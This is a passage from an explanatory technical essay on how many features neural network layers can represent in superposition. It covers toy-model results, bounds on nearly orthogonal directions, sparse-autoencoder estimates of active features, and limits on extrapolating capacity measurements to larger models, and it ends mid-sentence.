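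Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, study tasks in which a model must work out what to look for and then find it in a long text. They prove that a purely recurrent model needs a large state for such tasks, and that a transformer whose attention is limited to a window needs either a long window or many layers. In their synthetic experiments, small hybrids matched or outperformed pure models with up to six times as many parameters.

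They also note that developers have scaled hybrids up to about 50 billion parameters, and cite Nvidia's Nemotron-H models, which run faster than comparable transformers and score better on standard evaluations. This fits the prediction that developers can replace many of a model's attention layers without losing much. It is weaker evidence about recall, because a good overall score can hide a recall deficit. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, for example, when asked an ordinary trivia question, the transformer gave the answer found in an edited document 16 per cent of the time and the Kimi model 14 per cent. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that came before the answer in the document, the figures were 74 and 60 per cent.

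In a hybrid model whose attention layers can attend to the whole text, the state-size bound applies only to the recurrent layers. The attention layers keep a separate record that grows with the text, so the size of the recurrent state does not set an upper limit on what the whole model can recall.

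## How many features can one layer hold in theory and in toy networks?

A layer's activations have a fixed size, which limits how many features they can represent. A layer of width d can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more if the directions may overlap slightly. How many of these a network can use depends mostly on how many features are active at once.

### What the 2022 toy model does

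The toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained has one weight matrix, W, and a list of biases, b. Its input x is a list of m feature values. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first line compresses the m features into d numbers, where d is smaller than m, and each column of W is the direction for one feature. The second line tries to recover the features. It takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, adds that feature's bias and replaces negative results with zero, which is what a ReLU does. Training reduces the loss

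loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all inputs and features, and Iᵢ is the importance that the experimenter has given to feature i.

Without the ReLU, superposition never lowers the loss, and the network keeps only the d most important features. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Suppose there are five features and two dimensions. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. As the features become rarer, it represents more of them. In somewhat larger networks, the extra features first formed opposite pairs, in which one direction is the negative of the other, and then more complex shapes. When five equally important features were each active 5 per cent of the time, their directions in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon.

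Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the rest are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and one feature is active at full strength, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones, so the network recovers a single active feature well. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at full strength, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.19, and the ReLU can't correct this.

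This is why sparsity matters. When each of the five features is active 5 per cent of the time, only one in ten of the inputs with any active features has more than one, compared with more than eight in ten when each feature is active 50 per cent of the time.

The best arrangement can also change abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer than the others, the pentagon at first shifted to give it less space. Once it was rare enough, the other four features formed two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare one.

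### Representing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes representing features linearly from reading them linearly, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A layer represents features linearly if its activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value (h = Wx). A feature can be read linearly if the dot product of the activations with some vector, called a probe, is always within a small error ε of the feature's value.

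Linear reading matters because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a dot product. If recovering a feature takes a more complex calculation, the neuron can't use the feature in one step.

The probe for a feature need not point in the same direction as the feature. In an example from the paper, the direction for "happy" is (1, 0) and the direction for "cat" is (1/2, √3/2), which is only 60 degrees away. The probe (0, 2/√3) still reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. The probe (1, −1/√3) does the same for "happy".

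With this distinction, we can ask how wide a layer must be to hold m features when at most k of them are active in any input:

- If any method of decoding is allowed, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classic result from 2006 in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder considers every list of feature values that would produce the observed activations and chooses the one with the smallest total absolute value.
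- If decoding must be linear, a width of order k² log m is enough. Garg and colleagues prove this and also prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(m/k), so k² log m is close to the best possible.

Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width needed for general decoding but nearly quadruples the width needed for linear reading. In both cases, the total number of features can grow exponentially with width if the number of active features stays fixed. These results give growth rates with unspecified constants, so the lower bound on width doesn't give a maximum number of features for any particular layer.

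### How the proofs work

Garg and colleagues show that a width of order k² log m is enough by picking directions at random and using each direction as its own probe. Each entry of a direction is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a coin flip. The dot product of two directions is then the average of d coin flips, and the chance that it exceeds t in size is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so if m² exp(−dt²/2) is less than 1, there is some chance that no pair's dot product exceeds t in size. Such a set of directions must therefore exist. With k active features, the total interference is at most kt. Setting t = ε/k keeps it to at most ε, and solving for d gives a width of order k² log m / ε².

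The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every choice of directions and probes. The probes' responses form a table with m rows and m columns, in which entry (i, j) is the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed d, because everything the probes read passes through d numbers. Alon's 2003 theorem shows that a large table with ones on the diagonal and tiny entries everywhere else must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair whose interference is above ε/k.

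Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a network must contain, then implies that there are so many such pairs that at least one probe responds to 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so when exactly k of the features with same-sign responses are active, the probe's reading is off by more than ε. The probes therefore can't read every input correctly from a layer that narrow.

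Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for probes followed by a bias and any increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, when features are either present or absent. The output step of the 2022 toy model is a probe of this kind.

They also show that readable features don't need to be nearly perpendicular. Adding the same long vector to every feature's direction makes all the directions almost parallel. Linear reading still works if the probes are nearly perpendicular to the added vector, because it depends on the overlap between each probe and the other features' directions. Different features must be nearly perpendicular only when the directions and probes all have lengths close to 1.

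### How many directions fit at GPT-3's width?

The proof for random directions also gives actual numbers. It guarantees that m directions with all overlaps below t exist if

m < exp(dt²/4)

OpenAI's GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. At t = 0.1, the formula gives about 22 trillion directions. At t = 0.05, it gives about 2,200, fewer than the 12,288 perpendicular directions the layer has anyway.

The second figure is low because the proof is weak, and the space has room for more directions. A standard way to improve the proof is to pick more random directions than needed, then discard one from each pair that overlaps too much. This guarantees exp(dt²/2)/4 directions, roughly the square of the first number. At t = 0.05, that is about 1.2 million.

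The tolerated overlap, t, depends on the number of active features, k. A present feature (value 1) can be distinguished from an absent one (value 0) only if the interference stays below 0.5, so t = 0.5/k. The table shows what each argument guarantees at a width of 12,288.

| Active features (k) | Largest overlap (t) | Directions, simple argument | Directions, after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
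| 8 | 0.0625 | 160,000 | 7 billion |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2,200 | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 0.025 | 7 | 12 |

When the number of active features, k, rises from 5 to 20, the guaranteed capacity falls from an extremely large number of features to one too small to be useful. A claim about how many features fit in a layer therefore means little without a value of k.

Popular accounts usually leave k out. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width, and suggests that this might help explain why larger models perform so much better. In the video version, a program adjusted 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions until every pair appeared to be between 89 and 91 degrees apart.

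That demonstration was wrong, as the written version explains. The program's cost function barely penalised extreme overlaps, so a few pairs of vectors ended up pointing in almost the same or opposite directions. These pairs were hard to see at the edges of the plot. Sanderson and Sun now think that 100 dimensions are too few for such a tight range of angles. They pass on calculations by a viewer, Nick Yoder, who found that a range of 89 to 91 degrees gives little room for extra vectors below about 250,000 dimensions. But at 85 degrees, he estimated that GPT-3's width holds "well over 40 Billion vectors" and probably more than 10¹⁷.

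The corrected claim is geometrically sound. An angle of 85 degrees corresponds to an overlap of 0.087, for which the discarding argument guarantees more than 10¹⁹ directions. But this overlap keeps the worst-case interference below 0.5 only if no more than five features are active at once.

How much directions overlap depends on the layer's width as well as the number of directions. According to *how much superposition is there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less than 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions do. The post measures this by taking each direction's largest overlap with any other and averaging over all directions.

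### Typical interference is much milder

The guarantee in the table covers every input, including one in which all the active features shift a probe's output the same way. When feature directions are random, such inputs are very rare because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel.

We can estimate the usual error from the same coin flips. The overlap between two random directions has an average of zero and a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.009 at GPT-3's width. If k features are active at full strength, their combined interference has a typical size of

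√(k/d)

The typical error is 0.03 with 10 active features and 0.09 with 100. With 100 active features out of a million, a threshold of 0.5 is more than five times the typical error. There would be about 0.015 false detections per input on average, or one in roughly every 65 inputs. Under the discarding argument, ruling out errors on every input would require a width of about 1.2 million.

If the largest of m typical errors only has to stay below 0.5, the required width is about 8k ln m, which grows in proportion to k, not k². This resembles the critical width of roughly k log(m/k) that Guo and colleagues found in their version of the toy model. So the nearly quadratic growth in width that Garg and colleagues prove applies to linear reading that never fails. A network trained to reduce its average loss may still fail occasionally.

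This more generous estimate assumes that which features are active together is unrelated to their directions. If features that often occur together interfere in ways that add up, errors that would be rare for random combinations could be common, so it matters whether real features are sparse and independent.

### Estimating the tolerance from open models

Nobody chooses an overlap tolerance when training a language model, so anyone estimating a real model's capacity has to choose one. In *Representational Capacity*, Alexander Guha derives it from token embeddings. For each model, he scales the embeddings to length 1, calculates the overlap between every pair, and sets the tolerance at the average overlap plus two standard deviations. Overlaps above that level are supposed to reflect real relationships, such as the one between "cat" and "cats", and the rest are supposed to be incidental.

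For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, the tolerance is 0.0645. Guha first used this value in a formula fitted to random vectors and got about 277 directions, far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens. He concluded that training packs directions much better than chance does. He then adjusted sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors to make their largest overlap as small as possible, and fitted a new formula to the results, which gives Llama 2 7B about 40 million directions. Embeddings take up some of these, which leaves fewer for features.

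The comparison with 277 does not support the conclusion about training. Both formulas describe the largest overlap in a set of vectors, but some pairs of tokens overlap by more than the tolerance. Overlaps between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the same calculation would give random vectors a tolerance of 0.031. By this measure, the trained embeddings overlap more than random vectors do.

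The 40 million figure is also a long extrapolation from experiments with at most 32,000 vectors. Guha reports two versions of the new formula, one with a single fitted constant and one with four, and both match his data closely. The 40 million comes from the four-constant version. The one-constant version would give about 2.2 billion directions for the same model, over 50 times as many.

The result is also extremely sensitive to the tolerance. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but their tolerances are 0.0996 and 0.0441. Their estimated capacities are about 8 × 10¹⁵ and 44 million, a difference of a factor of nearly 200 million. Guha treats Llama 2 70B as an outlier and warns that absolute capacities are unreliable, although he thinks comparisons between models are still informative. Even comparisons are hard to interpret, because with a higher tolerance, fewer features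 can be active before the worst-case interference becomes too large. At an error of 0.5, the two tolerances allow 5 and 11 active features.

Sources also disagree about how much careful placement helps. The LessWrong post argues that it gains almost nothing because random directions are already close to optimal. Its author credits the mathematics to the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The disagreement may arise partly because the sources consider different numbers of directions. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, Guha's fitted formulas give a largest overlap of about 0.025 if the vectors are optimised and 0.088 if they are random, so placement clearly helps there. The post is mainly concerned with billions or trillions of directions. Neither formula is a proved maximum. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) notes that the question is closely tied to open problems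 in sphere packing.

The biggest assumption is that the tolerance for token embeddings also applies to features. Guha presents this as a hypothesis, arguing that embeddings and features occupy the same space and that later layers read both with dot products.

But a token is not a feature. Luisto points out that if a model represents meanings as nearly perpendicular directions, most embeddings will combine several of these directions. The embeddings for "cat" and "dog" could then overlap because both contain an "animal" direction, even if the directions for the underlying features hardly overlap. The overlap between tokens would partly measure shared meaning, not the interference that the model tolerates.

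Some models don't fit the method. Luisto found that the average overlap between token embeddings was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older language model from Google. Guha excludes models with tolerances above 0.2 because their embeddings are not nearly perpendicular and the formula gives absurd results, such as 2 × 10²⁰ directions at a width of 2,048. Those models may still use superposition, since Garg and colleagues' construction shows that features can share a large common component and still be easy to read.

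### Directions, learned features and computation

Even a correct count of the available directions would not show how many features a network has learned. At GPT-3's width, the simple argument guarantees 22 trillion directions for five active features. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would hold 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. That is about an eighth of a bit per direction, far too little to specify 22 trillion unrelated features. The number of parameters therefore sets a much lower limit than the number of directions on features that a model has to learn one by one. This limit doesn't apply to features that follow from a rule, such as one for every combination of a colour and an object, because the network would only need to store the rule.

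The training data may also set a limit. The LessWrong post takes 10 trillion as a reasonable upper bound on the number of concepts, since that is roughly one per token in a typical pretraining run.

When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on many equally important and equally sparse features, the number of features learned grew only in proportion to width, not exponentially. This is consistent with the exponential bounds, in which k, the number of features active at once, stays fixed as the total number of features, m, grows. Here each feature is active with a fixed probability, so a network that represents twice as many features also has twice as many active at once. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, k is m/100, and k log(m/k) is proportional to m.

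To apply the exponential bounds to a frontier model, we therefore have to assume that the number of features active in each passage stays roughly constant as the total number of features grows. If the number active grows in proportion to the total, the number of features a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its width.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition, as well as store them, by training one to output the absolute value of each input. A ReLU network can calculate this exactly with two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Their network had fewer hidden neurons than features, but it could still do the calculation when the features were sparse. This shows that computation in superposition is feasible for one simple function that treats each feature separately.

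The next layer can't give each feature its own neuron. Garg and colleagues point out that even a layer with d² neurons has only d² probes, far fewer than the exponential number of features the previous layer could hold. Each MLP layer in GPT-3 has just under 50,000 neurons, according to Sanderson and Sun.

Counting parameter settings gives a rough upper limit on how many new features a layer can compute. Suppose the directions for all features are fixed in advance, and an MLP layer has to compute m new features, each active only when a particular pair of m existing features is active. For example, a Michael Jordan feature might require both "Michael" and "Jordan". There are about m²/2 possible pairs for each new feature, so specifying the pairs for all of them takes about m log₂(m²/2) bits. The layer's parameters must hold at least that much information for it to correctly compute whichever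 set of pairs is specified.

An MLP layer in GPT-3 has about 1.2 billion parameters, or 19 billion bits at 16 bits each, which limits it to about 350 million new features. This is far more than the number of neurons but tens of thousands of times smaller than the 22 trillion directions. The limit also grows much more slowly with width than the number of directions does. The number of arbitrary features a layer can compute grows at most about as fast as its number of weights, which grows with the square of the width.

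The trained networks in the storage experiments kept only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a trained layer probably computes far fewer than 350 million unrelated features of this kind.

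## Are the features of real language models as sparse and independent as the toy data?

Real features are probably not as sparse and independent as the toy data, and they seem to differ from it in several ways. Some of these differences reduce the number of features a model can represent and others increase it, so no single correction turns a capacity figure from a toy model into an estimate for a real one.

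In its basic form, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues makes five assumptions about the data and the task:

- All features are equally common. If some are much rarer, a layer of the same width may leave the rarest ones out.
- Features are active independently of one another. If they tend to occur together, a layer can hold more of them or fewer, depending on the pattern.
- Each feature is one-dimensional, so a single number describes it. A feature with two or more dimensions takes up more room, but it may replace many one-dimensional ones.
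- The list of features is fixed. In a real model, the count depends on how finely a researcher divides up the concepts.
- The network has to reproduce its input. A language model only has to predict the next token, so it can ignore features that don't help and store others more compactly.

### Rare features and features left out

Guo and colleagues found that a layer narrower than the critical width leaves some features out. Their simplest experiments used 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average, and a width of 350 was enough to represent all 10,000. In much narrower layers, each feature's direction had either normal length or almost zero length, and the network ignored the features with almost zero length. Even these layers represented more features than they had dimensions.

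The split comes from a trade-off. Ignoring a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, however wide the layer is. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer widens. Below the critical width, ignoring some features gives a lower loss than representing them all, and the loss falls only slowly as the layer widens. Above it, every feature has a direction, so extra width reduces interference, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

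Guo and colleagues then made some features more common than others, using a power law in which a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^ε. The network represented the most common features first and gave them more of the space, which is why uneven frequencies raise the critical width. The clean split between represented and ignored features held only up to an ε of about 1. In much steeper distributions, the feature vectors became gradually shorter from common to rare features, with no clear cutoff.

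Language may be close to that boundary. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which is the case ε = 1. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) cites evidence that the concepts found in language models also have roughly Zipfian frequencies. If so, whether a real layer represents a rare feature may be a matter of degree, and any count of features will depend on a cutoff.

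Uneven frequencies also favour large feature counts. Under Zipf's law each added feature is rarer than the last, so the number of active features, k, stays nearly constant as the total grows, as the exponential capacity formulas require. Even if the most common feature is active in every input, a million features that follow the law exactly have only 14.4 active on average, and a trillion have only 28.2.

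### Features that occur together

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues made the number of active features vary more between inputs than it would by chance, so that features tended to be active together. This raised the critical width. No feature in this experiment was more closely tied to one feature than to another, whereas in real text "December" appears with "Christmas" more often than with "August".

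Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of correlation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They kept the network from the 2022 toy model but replaced the synthetic data with word data from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and the presence of each word was one feature. The researchers therefore still knew the true features, but the frequencies and correlations came from real text.

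With these data, interference can help. When "December" is active, it raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right because the two words often occur together. A network can exploit this by giving related words similar directions, whereas the 2022 toy model spread its features as far apart as it could. The months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they go with. A linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variation in the month features, although no two months had perpendicular directions.

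This lets a layer hold more features than we would expect from the formulas for independent features. In a network of width 800, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and the network's non-linear step made another 4,073 recoverable. But a word counted as recovered at a score of only 0.5, so many of the readings may have been rough.

The network infers some words from context. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network could hardly recover it. In real passages, it recovered "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with scores above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it. Whether this network represents "Beatles" depends on the test. It does not if a capacity formula has to hold for every combination of features, but it could if the formula measures average error on ordinary text.

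Prieto and colleagues found that the effect was strongest in narrow layers and networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers also use for language models. Filtering out interference requires every feature's direction to have a length of about 1, so the total squared weight is roughly equal to the number of features. When the features are strongly correlated, a network that exploits the correlations needs a total squared weight only about equal to the number of dimensions. Related words formed clear clusters at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800, but weight decay restored the clusters. Real language models show similar clusters, which suggests that they use correlations in the same way, but the experiment doesn't measure how much capacity they gain from doing so.

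### Features with more than one dimension

A language model might represent the days of the week as seven separate features or as positions on one circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) devised a test to tell the difference. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and features for different dog breeds are never active together.

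To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. They grouped latents that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the result in two dimensions at a time. They then calculated two scores:

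- The separability index is the smallest amount of information, over all rotations, that one axis gives about the other. If it is zero, the feature splits into independent parts.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall close to zero along any single line while the feature is active. If it is high, the feature may really be several features that take turns.

In one plane, the days of the week scored 0.95 bits on separability and 0.475 on the mixture index. The circle was harder to split than typical groups of latents on both measures. Days, months and the years of the twentieth century all formed circles in the right order in GPT-2 small, as did days and months in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues then altered the circular representations inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them to do arithmetic with days and months.

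This is good evidence that some features in language models have more than one dimension. It doesn't show how common such features are, and all three models are far smaller than a frontier model. The search would also miss any feature that the SAE didn't capture.

A circle doesn't always mean a multi-dimensional feature either. The months in the Wikipedia experiment also formed a circle, but the experimenters had put in twelve separate features, and the circle came from how often the months appear together. Prieto and colleagues contrast this with a network whose task was to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so there were no correlations to reproduce, but the network still arranged 1,000 cities as a map because coordinates are useful for calculating directions. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers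 kept only the two coordinates in the city representations, and to 22 per cent when they removed only the coordinates.

For that task, two features largely replace the 1,000 separate city features that a model might have used. A count of features in a real model could therefore be off by a large factor, depending on which description is right. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how features occur together, but leave applying this check to more complex models for future work.

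Multi-dimensional features can also distort feature counts based on SAEs. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the SAEs kept improving slightly as they used more latents, each covering a shorter arc. A single circle could take up dozens of latents. If extra latents for a common feature like this keep improving the SAE, a larger SAE may use them there instead of on rarer features.

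They worked out when this would become a serious problem. Suppose that the frequency of features falls as 1/rank^(1+α), and that n latents reduce the error on each feature to n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, ten times as many latents would find about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single multi-dimensional feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

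Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody has measured α or β for a real model. Encouragingly, they found that the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as position on the circle. The day and month circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, since the strength of the feature changes the radius.

### Why the number of active features is hard to measure

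Capacity formulas need a value for k. Counting how many SAE latents are active on a typical token gives one, but the person who trains the SAE controls that count, directly through a setting in some designs and through a penalty on active latents in others. If someone trains an SAE to use 50 latents per token and then puts k = 50 into a capacity formula, the resulting capacity reflects that setting and is weak evidence about the language model.

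The choice matters because, under the k² rule for linear reading that never fails, doubling k quadruples the width needed for the same number of features. The table also applies the looser rule for random directions (a width of about 8k ln m for m features) to GPT-3's width of 12,288.

| Active features (k) | Width needed under the k² rule, relative to k = 50 | Features at GPT-3's width under the forgiving rule |
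|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 22 trillion |
| 100 | 4 | 4.7 million |
| 200 | 16 | 2,200 |

At k = 200, the forgiving rule allows fewer features than the layer has dimensions, so this kind of superposition would have no benefit. Nobody knows which row, if any, describes GPT-3.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) looked for a way to choose the right number of active latents for an SAE. They built toy data with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, and trained SAEs with different numbers of active latents. With 11, the SAE learned the true features. With 5, its latents became blends of features that tend to occur together. Reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, doesn't reveal this mistake, because the blended SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and limited to 5 active latents.

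They noticed that latents overlap more when they blend features, so the number of active latents that minimises overlap should be close to the true k. This held in their toy data. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, overlap rose sharply when the number of active latents fell below about 200. SAEs with about 200 active latents also did best on a separate test of recognising concepts from only a few latents. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents, even for large models.

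This is better than choosing k arbitrarily, but it doesn't determine k precisely. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of k. For another, it was lowest at a k of around 200 with one type of SAE and between 250 and 300 with a second. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values of k that are clearly too low. They also suspect that a single k can be too high for some latents and too low for others. A k of 200 is also hard to reconcile with a strict Zipf's law, which would allow an average of at most 28 active features even if there were a trillion features. Either the most common features are closer to one another in frequency than Zipf's law implies, or some of the 200 latents do not correspond to separate features.

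Hierarchies make k even harder to define. On the token "Canada", a model might represent "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". Since Canada is always a country, an SAE can use fewer latents by merging "country" into a latent for "Canada", a problem known as feature absorption. The number of active latents then falls even though the language model has not changed.

An SAE can also learn latents for combinations of independent features. Suppose two independent features are each active 10 per cent of the time. With one latent for each feature, 0.2 latents are active on average. With three latents, for "both", "only the first" and "only the second", the average is 0.19. The larger set looks sparser, so the total number of features and the value of k obtained from an SAE both depend on how it divides the features into latents.

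### Do layers run out of room or of features?

Capacity formulas give the number of features a layer can represent, but a model may have fewer useful features than that. This distinction matters for an argument in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024), which also appeared as a forum post, *Scaling Laws and Superposition* (2024). Katta argues that two popular ideas can't both be true. One is that superposition fully explains how models represent features. The other is that features are universal, meaning that two models with the same training data and performance learn identical features.

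Katta compares two models with the same number of parameters, one twice as wide as the other. Because the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the width squared times the number of layers, the wider model has only a quarter as many layers. Earlier experiments on scaling laws, the formulas for predicting a model's loss from its size and data, found that such changes in shape barely affect performance. If both models learn the same features and divide them evenly among their layers, each layer of the wider model holds four times as many features in twice the width, or twice as many per dimension. Denser packing requires sparser features, but sparsity depends on the data, which are the same for both models.

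One reader of the post replied that the conflict disappears if layers have far fewer meaningful features than they have room for. For example, if each feature is active in 1 per cent of inputs, the formula in the argument allows about 22 features per dimension, up to a constant factor, so going from 5 to 10 would cause no difficulty. Katta had assumed that models operate close to the limit but knew of no evidence for or against this from real models.

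The reply is enough to block the argument, which has other weaknesses. Features can persist through many layers, so dividing them evenly among layers may be wrong. Two models can also perform equally well without learning identical features.

Some evidence now suggests that the layers of existing models have room for the features they need. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, report that open language models are in a regime of strong superposition and that their loss falls in inverse proportion to their width, the same pattern that Guo and colleagues found above the critical width. This evidence is indirect because wider models usually also have more layers and parameters, which could themselves lower the loss.

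Narrower models may not have room for all the features. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka of small models trained to imitate a larger one. When the small models were narrower than a critical width, their loss stopped improving at a level that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

Guo and colleagues also suggest estimating the number of features in language from a model's width and loss. This would still require knowing k, the number of features active at once. The critical width depends on k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features, and very different pairs of n and k give the same value. For example, a value of 265 fits 10,000 features with 50 active, about 205,000 with 30 active, or 1,400 with 100 active.

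## Do capacity measurements keep their value as models grow?

Someone who applies a toy result to a larger model may be carrying over any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- A constant, such as 3.6 bits per parameter. Someone has to measure it near the size of the large model, or explain why it should not depend on size.
- A functional form, such as storage growing in proportion to the number of parameters. A form can hold even if nobody knows the constant. The best evidence for it is a prediction that comes true at sizes outside the range used to fit the curve.
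- A ranking, such as one network design storing more than another. Researchers can check it by comparing the two designs at both sizes, even if they can't measure either capacity in bits.

The way capacity scales with model size can stay the same even when the amount stored per parameter changes. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored half as much after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000, but storage grew in proportion to the number of parameters in both cases.

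### From 7 million parameters to a trillion

The largest network in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has 6.86 million parameters, although their text mentions networks of up to 20 million. Inkling, an open model that Allen-Zhu mentions in a later paper in the same series as the biography experiments, has 975 billion parameters, about 142,000 times as many as the largest network in the table. Inkling is also a mixture-of-experts model, whereas Morris and colleagues tested only the GPT-2 design.

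Morris and colleagues tested their curve for the success of membership-inference attacks on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The test gives some evidence that the form of the curve holds for larger models, but it can't confirm their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The curve multiplies the ratio of capacity to dataset size by a number they fitted to their smaller models. If every model really stored 2 bits per parameter, the fitted number would have been larger and the predictions would have been the same.

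Comparing the two models tests whether capacity stays proportional to the number of parameters. If it does, the attack should work equally well on both, because the larger model has 12.6 times as many parameters and each of its three datasets was 12.6 times as large as the smaller model's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the two models' scores were similar for the smallest and largest datasets. For the middle dataset, where the predicted score was 0.75, the attack scored 0.66 on the smaller model and 0.71 on the larger one. Judging by how slowly scores fall as datasets grow, this difference could reflect a change of about a third in capacity per parameter.

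There is rough, indirect evidence that storage stays proportional to parameter count up to 1.5 billion parameters, but Inkling is more than 600 times larger.

### Why a larger model can fall short on the same budget

Filling a network to capacity takes data and repetition, and a larger network needs more data. If the training budget stays fixed, the larger network trains on each item fewer times and may store less per parameter, even if its capacity per parameter is the same.

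Suppose an experimenter trains each network on 400 million biographies, counting repeats. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 10 million parameters can store about 400,000 people at roughly 50 bits each. It would see each person 1,000 times, which was enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's networks to reach 2 bits per parameter. A network with 100 million parameters needs 4 million people to fill it, so it would see each person only 100 times. With that many exposures, their networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. Measured capacity per parameter would therefore halve when the network grows tenfold, but only because the fixed training budget gives the larger network fewer exposures to each person.

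Morris and colleagues' runs include a small example of this. They trained on every dataset for a million steps, so they made fewer passes over the larger ones. One network stored nearly the same total from most of the datasets large enough to fill it. But with 8 million strings, each seen about 250 times, it had stored only about 55 per cent as much when training stopped. Morris and colleagues expect the total would have kept rising with more passes.

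To keep the number of exposures constant, an experimenter has to increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters. The computation per token also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the total computation grows with the square of that number. Repeating the largest run in the capacity table at Inkling's size, with the same number of exposures, would take about 20 billion times as much computation.

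The biography test would be just as impractical. Filling a trillion parameters at 2 bits each would take biographies of about 40 billion invented people. Showing the model each biography a thousand times would take about 2 quadrillion words, well over 100 times the 15 trillion tokens that developers used to train the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier.

A low storage figure for a large model is weak evidence of lower capacity per parameter unless the experimenter kept the number of exposures constant, meaning how many times the model saw each fact in training. Allen-Zhu and Li kept it constant, which is one reason their ratio stayed flat as the networks grew. Their evidence supports a constant rate when models get the same number of exposures, but doesn't show that the rate stays constant when they get the same training budget.

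### A curve fitted to tiny vectors

Researchers sometimes extend a fitted formula far beyond the sizes they tested. For example, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied search systems that turn every document and query into a vector, then return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. They asked how many documents such a system can handle if every possible pair of documents must be the top two results for some query.

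They left language out and adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training could no longer get every pair right. They kept to small sizes because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. For instance, 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents, and 100 documents needed more than 18. The limits followed a cubic curve almost perfectly, with an r² of 0.999:

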